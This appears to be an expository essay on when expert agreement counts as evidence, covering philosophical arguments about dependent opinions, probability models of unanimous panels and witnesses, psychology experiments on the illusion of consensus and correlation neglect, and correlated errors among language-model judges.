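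The experiments on false balance do not test this argument, because their experts disagreed about the claim in question. Nagler and colleagues' longitudinal experiment comes closer to testing it, because the disputes and the settled advice were about different behaviours. On average, participants seem to have taken the disputes as a reason to doubt health advice in general, rather than as a sign that health experts think for themselves.

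## A guru's followers and a unanimous line-up: when further agreement adds little

If four engineers copy a fifth, their agreement gives the woman below the dam no evidence beyond the fifth engineer's opinion. Goldman made the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice might count 1,001 people on the guru's side, but she has only one person's judgment. The followers add no evidence even though they are as reliable as the guru, since people who share all of his beliefs on a topic are right exactly as often as he is. Goldman compared them to people who pass on a rumour. Hearing it from a fourth person should not make it more believable if all four uncritically repeat the same story.

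### Why a blind follower adds nothing

When a guru and a follower both accept a claim, the likelihood ratio for their two opinions together is the product of two fractions. P(A | B) means the probability of A if B is true.

**[P(guru accepts | true) / P(guru accepts | false)] × [P(follower agrees with guru | true) / P(follower agrees with guru | false)]**

If the guru is right 70% of the time, the first fraction is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. A blind follower always agrees, so the second fraction is 1/1 and the product is still 2.33. The product is also unchanged if the follower agrees 80% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A follower who agrees 90% of the time when the guru is right and 60% of the time when the guru is wrong has a ratio of 1.5. For a novice who started at even odds, this follower's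 agreement would raise the probability that the guru is right from 70% to 78%.

### Judgment in choosing whom to follow

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects the general principle that opinions add no evidence unless they are independent. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, explains Coady's reply in terms of meta-expertise, the ability to recognise who is an expert. A follower with this ability has used judgment in choosing a leader, even if he never examines the leader's claims.

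Suppose two equally reliable gurus give opposite answers, so that their opinions cancel out. Ten people can't answer the question themselves, but each has a 60% chance of picking the guru who is right. One person's choice has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If all ten choose the same guru without influencing one another, the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. There is then a 98% probability that this guru is right, even though none of the ten has looked at the evidence for his claim.

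This example does not refute Goldman's calculation. People who choose their guru well are more likely to follow one who is right, so they don't fit Goldman's definition of a non-discriminating reflector. But Coady's reply shows that a novice can't dismiss a majority just because most of its members rely on a few colleagues. Alexandra finds this reply persuasive for climate change because, even if most climate scientists took the conclusion from a handful of specialists, they are well placed to know which specialists deserve trust.

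The reply is weaker if people choose their leaders for the same bad reason. Alexandra raises a similar objection to Coady, who argues that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads because people tend to pass on only what they find plausible. Alexandra answers that people who share false beliefs will find the same falsehoods plausible, as when antisemitic accusations of ritual murder spread in medieval Europe. Workplace rumours do tend to be accurate, but colleagues have a stake in the facts, can often check them and know who is unreliable. People choosing an expert to follow often have none of these advantages.

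### Copying with and without thought

Jennifer Lackey (2013) went further than Coady and denied that philosophers can define any kind of dependence that makes an epistemic peer's agreement worthless. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, presents Lackey's argument using the example of a student who cheats in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, while Beth and Chad give the opposite one. All three are about equally good at logic. The student seems to have two votes against one until he learns that Chad copied Beth.

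For Lackey, the value of Chad's agreement depends on how he copied Beth. If he checked her working first, their shared answer is more likely to be right than Anna's unchecked one. If he only made sure that Beth was good at logic, his choice is some evidence of her reliability. Lackey calls both cases autonomous dependence. If Chad copied without any thought, she agrees that his answer would add nothing. But her reason is that he isn't Beth's peer, because he would have copied her even if she were hopeless at logic.

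Barnett replies that her explanation works only if peers are defined as people who reason equally well. If they are defined as people who are right equally often, someone who copies without thinking is a peer of the person he copies, and only his dependence on that person explains why his agreement adds nothing.

Information cascades also show that careful copying does not always add evidence. Economists described them in 1992, and Richardson, Davis and Keil (2023) illustrate them in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* with two burger restaurants. Alice's own evidence favours Bobcat Bite, but she sees Bob and Carol choose Louis' Lunch. If she assumes that each of them had evidence as good as hers, theirs outweighs hers two to one and she should follow them. Everyone who arrives later is in the same position and does the same. If each person's own evidence points to the better restaurant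 70% of the time, Bob's and Carol's choices make the probability that Louis' Lunch is better 84%, and a queue of fifty people does not raise it. Alice did not copy blindly, since she thought about what Bob and Carol knew, but later customers can learn nothing about her own evidence from her choice.

Experts can also depend on one another without any copying. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people go by their strut. Both methods are 90% reliable and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that one chicken is female and everyone else says it is male. One method must have failed, and an observer has no reason to suspect either more than the other, so she should give each answer a 50% chance. Nobody in the majority defers to anyone else, but their judgments together give no more evidence than one of them would,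 because they all use the same method. Barnett concludes that one opinion depends completely on another if knowing the second would let someone predict the first with certainty.

### A panel with one possible cause of error

A layperson usually cannot tell whether a panel (several experts who answer the same question) shares a method as completely as Barnett's chicken-sexers. She can only allow for some chance that it does. Suppose that with probability *c* a shared cause, such as a textbook or a survey, gives all the experts the same answer, which is right with probability *p*. Otherwise they answer independently, and each is right with probability *p*. The engineers who might all have copied a colleague were a case of this model with *c* at 0.5. If *n* experts all accept a claim:

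**posterior odds = prior odds × [c × p + (1 − c) × p^n] / [c × (1 − p) + (1 − c) × (1 − p)^n]**

Suppose *p* is 0.7, *c* is 0.2 and the starting odds are even. For three experts, the top line is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.343 = 0.414 and the bottom line is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.082. The odds are therefore about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%.

| Unanimous experts | Probability that they are right | Chance that the shared cause decided their answers | Probability if they were certainly independent |
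|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| 3 | 84% | 40% | 93% |
| 5 | 82% | 59% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 73% | 90% | 99.98% |
| 20 | 70% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |

The second and third experts to agree add evidence because the panel is probably independent. Independence becomes less likely as more experts agree, since independent experts who are each wrong 30% of the time should soon produce a dissenter. When five experts all agree, there is a 59% chance that their agreement has a shared cause, in which case their verdict is 70% likely to be right, and a 41% chance that they are independent, in which case it is 98.6% likely to be right. Overall, the verdict is 82% likely to be right.

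By the tenth expert, further agreement is weak evidence against the claim. If the claim is false, the first nine almost certainly agreed because of the shared cause, so the tenth is nearly certain to agree too. If it is true, the first nine may have agreed independently, and the chance that the tenth agrees is only about 94%. His agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.94, just below the ratio of 1 for a blind follower.

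In a very large panel, p^n and (1 − p)^n shrink towards zero, so the formula reduces to c × p divided by c × (1 − p), and *c* cancels out. A unanimous panel is then as informative as one expert, because its members almost certainly all repeated one answer. A smaller *c* delays the decline but doesn't change where it ends. With *c* at 0.01, unanimity is most convincing from six experts, who have a 97% probability of being right. For ten, the probability is still 92%.

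The model also implies that agreement among four of five experts can be better evidence than agreement among all five. Because the shared cause always produces unanimity, a single dissenter shows that the experts answered independently. A 4 to 1 majority therefore has a 93% chance of being right, compared with 82% for a unanimous five.

### Witnesses at a line-up

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a steeper decline in a model of police line-ups. They took their error rates from an experiment in which people watched a staged crime and then tried to pick out the culprit. Witnesses missed the culprit 48% of the time, and when he was absent, 80% of them chose somebody. Gunn and colleagues assumed that these people chose at random among six, so an innocent suspect had a 13% chance of being picked. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that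 each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. For example, the suspect might be the only person who fits the description.

The paper's figures imply that, if the odds of guilt start even, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses, then falls to 59% after ten and 52% after 13. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

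Confidence falls towards 50% in the line-up model, because a biased line-up leads witnesses to pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. The limit is 70% in the panel model, since the experts' shared answer is still right that often. Gunn and colleagues also considered a failure that leaves each observation slightly informative. Confidence then falls at first but eventually climbs towards certainty, because many weak independent observations add up. It doesn't recover in the panel model, because experts who share a cause give only one judgment between them.

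The paper connects this result to an ancient rule of the Sanhedrin, the Jewish high court, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges. If all 23 voted to convict, the defendant went free. The Talmud's explanation is that judges must delay the sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues modelled the court using modern estimates of jury accuracy and assumed that in a biased trial each judge votes guilty 95% of the time. If 1% of trials are biased, guilt is about 99% probable in their model when 20 of the 23 judges vote to convict, but only about 59% probable when all 23 do. They warn that the exact curves are unlikely to be right, partly because real judges talk to one another. Their result makes the rule statistically reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the rabbis had this reason in mind.

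### When unanimity stays reassuring

Confidence falls only if independent experts would be unlikely to agree even when the claim is true. On an easy question, where each expert is right 97% of the time, independent experts often agree, so unanimity is hardly suspicious. With *c* still at 0.2, a unanimous answer from ten such experts has a 99.2% probability of being right.

Another example from Gunn and colleagues shows how extra agreement can stop helping without doing harm. Computers often test whether a large number is prime by repeating a check that every prime passes and that catches a composite number at least 75% of the time. A composite number should have at most a 1 in 2^128 chance of passing 64 times. But there is also a chance of about 2.6 in ten trillion that, within a month, a memory error makes the program accept every number. Repeating the check can't reduce the risk below that.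 Since a prime always passes, though, another pass is never evidence that the number is composite.

The decline also depends on how accurate the shared cause is. If the experts all rely on one excellent survey that is right 95% of the time, a very large unanimous panel has a 95% chance of being right, far better than one expert working alone. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, makes a related criticism of Dellsén, the philosopher who argued that open disagreement can support a consensus. Dellsén tried to prove that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable, other things being equal. He assumes that autonomous and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis. Since dependent groups agree more often overall, this assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false hypotheses.

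Suppose an autonomous group agrees on 40% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones. If half of all hypotheses are true, its agreement is right 80% of the time. A dependent group that agrees on 40% of the true hypotheses and 20% of the false ones is right 67% of the time, as Dellsén would expect. But a dependent group that agrees on 50% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones is right 83% of the time. Wright explains that this could happen because two specialists who talk may rule out alternatives that neither could rule out alone, and then agree on the truth more often. Dependence is therefore a reason for suspicion only when it spreads errors more than it corrects them.

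The shared cause must also produce nearly complete agreement, because if it left room for a few dissenters, a 4 to 1 vote would no longer prove that the experts were independent. Gunn and colleagues point out that real biases vary in strength, and that the result depends heavily on how common each strength is. Their two-state model gives a good reason to avoid extreme confidence, but it is poorly suited to estimating how many witnesses are too many in a real case.

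Someone with a long record of a panel's answers can check for signs of a shared cause. Five independent experts who are each right 70% of the time should be unanimous on 17% of questions, but in the model with *c* at 0.2 the figure is 34%. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, call a shortage of split votes a "dissent deficit". Such a deficit is evidence of correlated errors (mistakes that experts make on the same questions more often than they would if independent), but only after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy. A person who knows about just one vote can't make this check. She has to decide how likely a shared cause is before she sees the result, because otherwise she could dismiss any consensus she dislikes by suspecting one.

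### What makes a scientific consensus robust

Goldman worried about biases that affect a whole discipline. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, and a field that excludes some points of view may miss evidence that people with those views would have looked for. Novices will find such biases hard to detect, and asking more members of the same field won't help.

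Separate lines of evidence help because one mistake is less likely to affect them all. Suppose the woman below the dam hears from two teams of five engineers, one that drills cores and one that measures seepage. Within each team, there is a 20% chance that the engineers' answers have a shared cause. If the two possible causes are unrelated and both teams are unanimous, there is a 95% chance that the dam is sound, compared with 73% for ten engineers who might all share one cause.

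Wright develops this idea from the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who thought a theory gained strong support when different kinds of facts pointed to it. Ten identical experts who decide separately are like one expert who checks the same evidence ten times. Wright therefore values differences in relevant skills and knowledge as well as autonomy, because a group that can criticise a hypothesis from more perspectives is less likely to accept a false one. This is plausible, but he bases it on a claim about how groups reason rather than on probability theory, so it depends on whether groups use their members' differences.

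Further agreement among experts may add little evidence if they have reasons not to dissent. Norwegian and Swedish governments often appoint expert committees to advise on legislation, and Wright notes that the value of presenting a consensus can put members under pressure to go along with others. If a member would sign despite having doubts, her signature is almost as likely when the conclusion is wrong as when it is right (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Silence is more informative in a field that rewards people for finding errors, because someone who found a serious flaw would have a reason to publish it.

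A history of failed challenges can be strong evidence for the same reason. Suppose a serious challenge would overturn a false verdict half the time and never a true one. If a unanimous verdict from ten engineers survives three such challenges, each testing for a different kind of mistake, the probability that it is true rises from 73% to 96%. Surviving a challenge that had no real chance of exposing an error would not raise that probability at all, so the number of critics matters less than how well they could have tested the claim.

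Philosophers and historians disagree about which of these conditions matter most. Aviezer Tucker (2003) argues that a consensus indicates knowledge when shared knowledge explains it better than alternatives such as coercion or a common interest. He thinks this is most likely when the group is large, uncoerced and so varied that its members have little else in common. Boaz Miller (2013) also looks for the best explanation, but besides social diversity he requires that the consensus appear to rest on several kinds of evidence and that the members share standards for judging that evidence. Without shared standards, they may agree on the wording of a claim but mean different things by it. The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Why Trust Science?* (2019), puts more emphasis on how a diverse scientific community criticises and corrects claims.

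Miller's requirement that experts share standards is in tension with the search for independence, because a shared standard can lead them all to the same error. But experts need some common ground, since they can't correct one another without an agreed way to test claims. When discussing diversity, Wright is concerned with skills and knowledge, while Miller and Oreskes give weight to social background. The two kinds of diversity can overlap, as Goldman's example of excluded viewpoints suggests, but a committee of people from many countries who all trained in one method might still make the same mistake.

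## Four articles, one economist: whether people notice shared sources

People who know that copied opinions add little evidence still have to notice the copying. Harvey and colleagues (2018) examined 45 blogs that dispute climate science and found that about 80% of them relied on a single source, a blog about polar bears. A reader who sees ten such blogs agree may have only one source of evidence. This is a shared-source consensus, in which everyone repeats one original source, whereas in an independent consensus each source rests on separate evidence. A shared-source consensus can persuade people as much as an independent one, a finding psychologists call the "illusion of consensus".

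### Five articles about Japan's economy

Yousif, Aboody and Keil recruited 240 people in the United States for *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019) and randomly assigned them to three groups of 80. One group read five invented news articles, each citing a different expert. Four predicted that Japan's economy would continue to improve, and one predicted that it would not. The second group read the same five articles, except that the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. The third group read only one optimistic article and the pessimistic one. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

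People who read five articles but heard from only two experts had no more expert opinion to rely on than people who read two articles, yet their average rating was 13 points higher. The independent consensus raised ratings by 15 points, and the 2-point difference between the two kinds of consensus could easily be due to chance.

Forgetting the names does not explain the result. When participants later picked the cited experts out of a list of ten names, all three groups did much better than chance. The pattern was also the same among people who picked every cited expert and no one else. But a reader can recognise a name without having thought about what its repetition meant.

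But the published test statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 8 points for the difference between the two kinds of consensus. Taken alone, this experiment is consistent with an effect of 15 points for the independent consensus and only about half that for the shared-source consensus.

### Whether the readers had a good reason

The readers may not have made a mistake. Four journalists may all have cited the same economist because she is the best one. If so, their choice of source adds evidence, as the followers' choice does when they choose their guru well.

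Yousif and colleagues tried to weaken this explanation by replacing the journalists with students. In their second experiment, 240 new participants read essays about a proposed tax policy in Sweden, knowing that the students had been told to cite sources. The sources were real economic foundations. All four favourable essays contained the same six facts, so reading more of them added no new arguments. The results hardly changed, with an independent consensus raising agreement by 12 points and a shared-source consensus raising it by 11.

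Students are less able than journalists to check an economic claim, so this is good evidence that people were not simply relying on journalists to verify what they cite. But people may still have taken a source's popularity as a sign of its quality. The researchers concede that readers could have seen the students as a filter, for example by assuming that all four had picked the foundation with the most persuasive case.

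Suppose each economist is right 70% of the time and the reader starts from even odds. Leaving aside the pessimist, whom both groups heard, four independent economists who agree have a 97% chance of being right. A single economist would have to be right 97% of the time to deserve the same confidence. A reader may think an expert is more reliable because four people cite them, but probably not enough to raise the estimate from 70% to 97%.

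The gap is smaller if the reader also doubts that the four economists are independent, since they may all have used the same government statistics. If she gives a 20% chance that one shared cause decided all four answers, as in the panel model, the probability that they are right falls to 83%, and the much-cited economist needs to be only 83% reliable to match them. Equal ratings could therefore mean that people trust a shared source too much, that they doubt the independence of separate sources, or both.

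### Reminders and stated beliefs

Yousif and colleagues also tested whether people would discount a shared source if something drew their attention to it. They repeated the experiment about Japan's economy, but told participants in bold type to attend to the sources and asked them to identify the experts before giving their rating. The independent consensus now raised agreement by 14 points and the shared-source consensus raised it by 11. The difference was still not significant.

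The researchers then removed the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings in each group. Among the remaining people, the shared-source consensus was significantly less persuasive than the independent one, though still more persuasive than no consensus. Removing extreme answers makes the data look less variable, so an ordinary significance test will exaggerate how certain the difference is. But the researchers found the same pattern in a replication for which they had preregistered this analysis, and did not find it in their first two experiments, so the reminder may have helped a little.

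Across these three experiments, the independent consensus had an advantage of 2, 1 and 3 points, for an average of 2 points (95% interval roughly −1 to 5). These results are consistent with a small discount for shared sources or none, but they rule out the large discount we might expect if people counted experts instead of articles.

In a fourth experiment, participants first said whether they would find several articles more believable if each cited its own source or if all cited the same one. Half chose separate sources, 16% chose the same source and 33% considered them equally believable. Those who chose separate sources did not fully act on that answer. An independent consensus raised their agreement by 20 points, and a shared-source consensus raised it by 14.

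The 6-point difference was not significant, and Yousif and colleagues conclude that people who believe independence matters still fell for the illusion. They did, in that four articles with one source persuaded them far more than one article did. But this analysis compared groups of only about 40 people, and the interval for the difference runs from roughly −3 to 15 points, so they may well have given independence some weight.

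### A bear, an election and four retweets

People can discount a shared source when the claim is simple enough. In the fifth experiment, articles cited students who said that a bear had or had not appeared at a high school. Compared with one article on each side, four articles citing four different students raised belief by 23 points, while four citing the same student raised it by only 4, which was not a significant increase. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that are hard to know, such as economic forecasts.

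Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) suggested instead that people are unsure whether separate economists are independent. They asked Americans to read tweets about an invented election, four predicting that one candidate would win and one predicting that he would lose. The four agreeing tweets cited either the same polling company or four different ones. Connor Desai explains in Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* that the researchers expected people to be familiar with polls and to realise that several polls are better than one poll seen several times. Participants did find four polls more convincing than one. This fits Harkins and Petty's (1987) finding that several sources were no more persuasive than one when people knew the sources had all served on the same committee.

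The same sensitivity is harder to show on ordinary social media topics. In *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022) showed people four tweets for or against each of 12 claims, such as the claim that narcissists are more politically engaged. In the first experiment, four users either all shared the same news report or each shared a report of different evidence. Participants moved towards the majority view by the same amount in both cases. The result was almost identical in the second experiment, although a single user posted all four tweets.

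In the third experiment, the users made clear that they had formed their opinion by reading the study they shared. This time the researchers found a small effect of independence, and concluded that people take sources into account only when it is obvious that the speaker relied on them. They suggest that this also explains the election result, because each tweet directly reported a poll. The idea is sensible, since people often share articles they have barely read, but the evidence for it is weak. A statistical model that included independence predicted the ratings only marginally better than one that left it out. Tweets opposing a claim even appeared more persuasive when they shared a source.

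A likely reason for these results is that repetition itself affects beliefs. Ransom, Perfors and Stephens (2021), in *Social meta-inference and the evidentiary value of consensus*, varied the number of posts, people and arguments separately. The number of people on each side affected beliefs somewhat, but the number of posts mattered most. Many other experiments have found that people consider a statement more likely to be true after seeing it several times. In the experiment on Japan's economy, both consensus groups read three more optimistic articles than the comparison group did, so some of the 13 and 15 points may come from repetition rather than from any judgment about the sources.

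### Ten posts instead of four

If repetition inflates the effect of a shared source, the inflation should eventually level off. Fazio and colleagues (2022) showed people trivia statements up to 16 times over two weeks and found that further repetition made little difference after 5 to 10 exposures. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people also begin to distinguish the two kinds of consensus as the number of posts grows.

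Participants read invented posts by news outlets about genetically modified crops. Everyone started with one post reporting an expert in favour and one reporting an expert against, then read nine more in favour, in three batches of three. In one group, each new post cited a different expert from a different institution. In the other, different outlets kept citing the same expert. People rated their agreement after the first two posts and after each batch.

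After four posts in favour, the independent and shared-source groups had risen by similar amounts, as in the earlier experiments. After that, the independent group kept rising while the shared-source group stayed level. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which most of the experts opposed the crops. The Bayes factor for a difference in how the two groups changed was 6.7 in the first experiment, with 132 people, and 38 in the second, with 146. Since both groups had read the same number of posts, repetition alone cannot explain why only the independent group kept rising.

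However, the procedure may have made people more sensitive than they would be while scrolling through a news feed. Participants rated the same claim four times, and after reading three more posts about the same expert, they may have asked themselves whether they had learned anything since their last rating. The researchers also excluded people who badly misremembered the experts or the number of posts. They removed only about one person in nine, so this is unlikely to have produced the pattern, but the results describe people who had paid attention. Both experiments used the same topic, on which few people have strong opinions.

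### Differences between people

An average gap of 2 points could mean that everyone discounts shared sources slightly, or that a few people discount them a lot. To find out which, Alister, Ransom and colleagues had each participant judge 60 claims over two sessions (*Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, 2024). Participants rated how much they agreed with each claim before and after reading four posts about it. The four posters agreed and cited different sources for 20 claims, agreed and cited the same source for another 20, and split two against two on the remaining 20. The analysis included 75 people.

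Nearly all participants (96%) moved more when the posters agreed than when they were split, typically by 23 points. Only 30% responded clearly to whether the sources were independent, with 22% of the whole sample more persuaded by different sources and 8% by a shared one. The median difference was 9 points in both groups. On average, independent sources moved people 2 points more than a shared source.

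The 2025 journal version of the study, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, analyses 78 American adults and reaches the same conclusion. Most people were insensitive to whether sources were independent, and the rest did not all prefer the same kind of consensus.

People classed as "insensitive" may still have had a slight preference. With 20 claims of each kind, the researchers could detect a difference of about 9 points in one person, but probably not one of 1 or 2. The two sensitive minorities account for only a little over half of the 2-point average, so the other 70% probably slightly favored independence too. The minorities do seem to be real, because their members tended to prefer the same kind of consensus in both sessions (a correlation of 0.57). This correlation is somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected these people for having a clear preference across both sessions.

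The people who preferred a shared source may have thought the much-cited expert was the best one, but the data do not show their reasons. In other experiments by Connor Desai and colleagues, people often wrote that a frequently cited source must be especially credible. Readers also tend to take agreement itself as a sign of competence, according to *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025).

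### Why the experiments seem to disagree

| Experiment | Posts or articles on the majority side | What they cited | Advantage of independent over shared-source consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yousif and colleagues: Japan's economy | 4 | Experts | 2 points, not significant |
| Yousif and colleagues: student essays | 4 | Economic foundations | 1 point, not significant |
| Yousif and colleagues: bear | 4 | Students at the school | 19 points |
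| Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes: election | 4 | Opinion polls | Clear |
| Alister and colleagues, 2022: first two experiments | 4 | News reports of studies and expert testimony | None found |
| Alister and colleagues, 2024 | 4 | Mostly news organisations and universities | 2 points |
| Connor Desai and colleagues, 2025 | 4, rising to 10 | Experts | None clear at 4, growing afterwards |

Yousif and colleagues reported no difference for Japan's economy, and Alister and colleagues reported a small one for the 60 claims, but both found a gap of 2 points. Yousif and colleagues compared separate groups of 80, and would have needed well over a thousand people in each to detect a gap that small reliably. Alister and colleagues showed both kinds of consensus to the same people many times, which removes most of the variation between individuals and makes small differences detectable.

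Precision cannot explain the much larger effects in the bear and election experiments, where it is easy to see what an extra source contributes. Another student makes her own observation, and another polling company questions its own sample of voters. An extra economist, however, might have collected new data or read the same report as the others. A reader who does not know which has little reason to value four economists much more than one.

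This explanation fits better than the idea that people notice shared sources only when a claim is easy to verify. Alister and colleagues included both kinds of claims in their 2024 study, including some about events a witness could have seen, such as a mayor saving a child from a burning building. A consensus was more persuasive for verifiable claims, but the advantage of independent sources did not depend on the type of claim. However, the posters in the study shared reports by organisations, so readers did not read about several named witnesses as they did in the articles about the bear.

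More posts may work by making the same thing obvious. Someone who sees an economist's name twice can overlook the repetition, but by the tenth time it is hard to miss. None of the experiments in the table varied both the number of posts and the clarity of the sources, so we don't know whether ten posts would still make a difference if readers knew from the start which sources were independent.

### Double counting with money at stake

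Ratings of agreement have no correct answer, so it is hard to measure how large people's mistakes are. Economists avoid this problem by paying people for accurate estimates. They use the term "correlation neglect" for treating pieces of information as independent when their content partly overlaps.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of equal quality. In one task, one group saw all four estimates, 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate they could make was the average, 7.75.

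Another group saw A's estimate directly, but received the others only through three intermediaries, each of which averaged A's number with that of B, C or D. They therefore saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. From these they could work out the original numbers. For example, B's estimate must have been 9, because the average of 12 and 9 is 10.5. Someone who simply averaged the four numbers on the screen would get 9.88, because A's estimate was also part of the other three. The researchers describe an estimate between these two answers with a formula:

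**estimate = average of A to D + 3/8 × χ × (A − average of B, C and D)**

χ measures how much a person neglects the correlation. Someone who recovers the original estimates has a χ of 0 and gives A a weight of 25%, the same as every other computer. Someone who averages the numbers on the screen has a χ of 1 and gives A a weight of 62.5%. Full neglect makes the typical error about a third larger, because A gets most of the weight, but it does not push estimates up or down on average, since A is as likely to be too high as too low.

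Enke and Zimmermann report in their appendix that the median χ was 0.68 in the group with intermediaries and 0.05 in the other group. A person with a χ of 0.68 gives A about half the total weight. In two further versions of the task with the same structure, the medians were lower, at 0.39 and 0.24. As in the study of 60 claims, people differed widely. Most had a χ close to either 0 or 1, and those with better school grades and intelligence test scores neglected the correlation less.

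These participants could not begin until they had correctly calculated what the intermediaries would report in an example. They also had a financial reason to answer correctly. The group with intermediaries earned about €2.70 less, nearly half of what participants typically earned on top of their fixed payment. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the stakes, people spent longer on the tasks, but the median χ was still 0.65.

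Simplifying the task helped much more. With two computers and one intermediary, neglect disappeared, although this version was very easy because the intermediary's number was the right answer. When the researchers kept two computers but added more messages repeating the computers' estimates, the average χ rose from about 0 to 0.35. The arithmetic required was the same, so the extra messages seem to have made the overlap harder to notice.

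Drawing attention to the overlap also helped. In one version, participants alternated between original estimates and intermediaries, and the instructions emphasised the difference, which reduced the average χ from 0.54 to 0.29. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do had a similar effect. Most of these people evidently could do the calculation but did not realise they needed to.

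The task rules out the charitable reading of the newspaper experiments. Computer A was no better than the others, and the intermediaries did not choose it for its quality, so people who gave it extra weight were making a mistake. The experiment is very different from reading the news, but Enke and Zimmermann also found signs of correlation neglect with real newspaper reports about economic forecasts. A German institute had contributed to a joint forecast and published its own at the same time, and participants who read about both appeared to count its opinion twice.

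### Too little weight on majorities

The opposite mistake is also common. In *Majority rules*, Mercier and Morin (2019) reviewed experiments on how people respond when others agree, and found that participants usually give too much weight to their own opinion and too little to the majority's. By the counting rule, a 4 to 1 majority of independent people who are each right 70% of the time has a 93% chance of being right. A lone dissenter who keeps her first answer, or decides that the question is a toss-up, ignores most of that evidence.

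In experiments where people answer privately, they are more likely to adopt an answer when more people support it and when those supporters make up a larger share of the group. Even three- and four-year-olds change their minds more often when three people contradict them than when one does. But Mercier and Morin describe the evidence on group size and shared sources as mixed, because people respond well to them in some experiments and not at all in others. They suggest that people readily use the kinds of cues that were reliable during human evolution and ignore others by default. Hearing that several students saw a bear seems closer to those cues than noticing a name in a news article. But unless researchers decide in advance which cues qualify, this theory can explain almost any result.

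The experiment on Japan's economy may show both mistakes. The average rating was about 57 after one article on each side, about 70 after a shared-source consensus and about 72 after an independent one. If the ratings were probabilities and each expert was right 70% of the time, the counting rule would take someone from 57% to about 94% after four independent experts agreed and one dissented, so the readers who averaged 72 were too cautious. The rule would leave her at 57% after hearing one expert on each side, however many articles cited them, so the readers who averaged 70 were too confident. Real economic forecasts are less accurate and less independent than this calculation assumes, and a rating of agreement is not quite a probability, so the readers' caution is easier to defend than the comparison with 94% implies.

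General advice to be suspicious of agreement would lower people's confidence whatever the sources. That would help when the experts share one source but do harm when they have separate evidence. Telling people how each expert reached a conclusion would be more useful, especially with an explanation of why separate evidence is worth more than repeated reports of the same evidence.

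## Nine language models as judges

A reader of four articles about Japan's economy can check which economist each one cites, but a user can seldom tell which training texts shaped a language model's answer. Researchers therefore look for shared sources indirectly, by testing whether models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. The results matter to developers, who often use language models to grade other models' output and have several vote on each grade.

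### Why developers use panels of judges

People grade too slowly for many purposes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, which produced 11,055 free-text answers. Two language models graded all the answers, and legal experts graded a sample.

A single judge can have quirks, such as a preference for answers that resemble its own. Verga and colleagues (2024) found that panels of different small models graded better than one large model. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents act in risky situations, uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The panel's verdicts on a set of test cases were correct 74.7% of the time, compared with 76.5% for a panel of five.

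The hope behind larger panels rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which requires independent errors.

### The effective number of votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far nine judges from seven model families fall short of independence. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "a woman is waiting at a bus stop" leaves open whether she is waiting for her husband. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset of this kind. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct.

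On the main dataset, MNLI, the judges were wrong on 28 to 36% of items. If two typical judges made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 11% of items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 would mean errors on exactly the same items. With this correlation, both were wrong on about 19% of items.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as a correlated panel. For *k* judges whose errors have a mean correlation of *r*:

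**effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

The formula can be derived by scoring each judge 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Let *v* be the variance of one judge's score, which measures how much it varies from item to item. The average of *n* independent scores has variance v/n, and the average of *k* correlated scores has variance v × (1 + (k − 1) × r)/k. Setting these equal and solving for *n* gives the formula.

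Kohli's nine judges provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Five of them would provide 1.96 on average. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would provide fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

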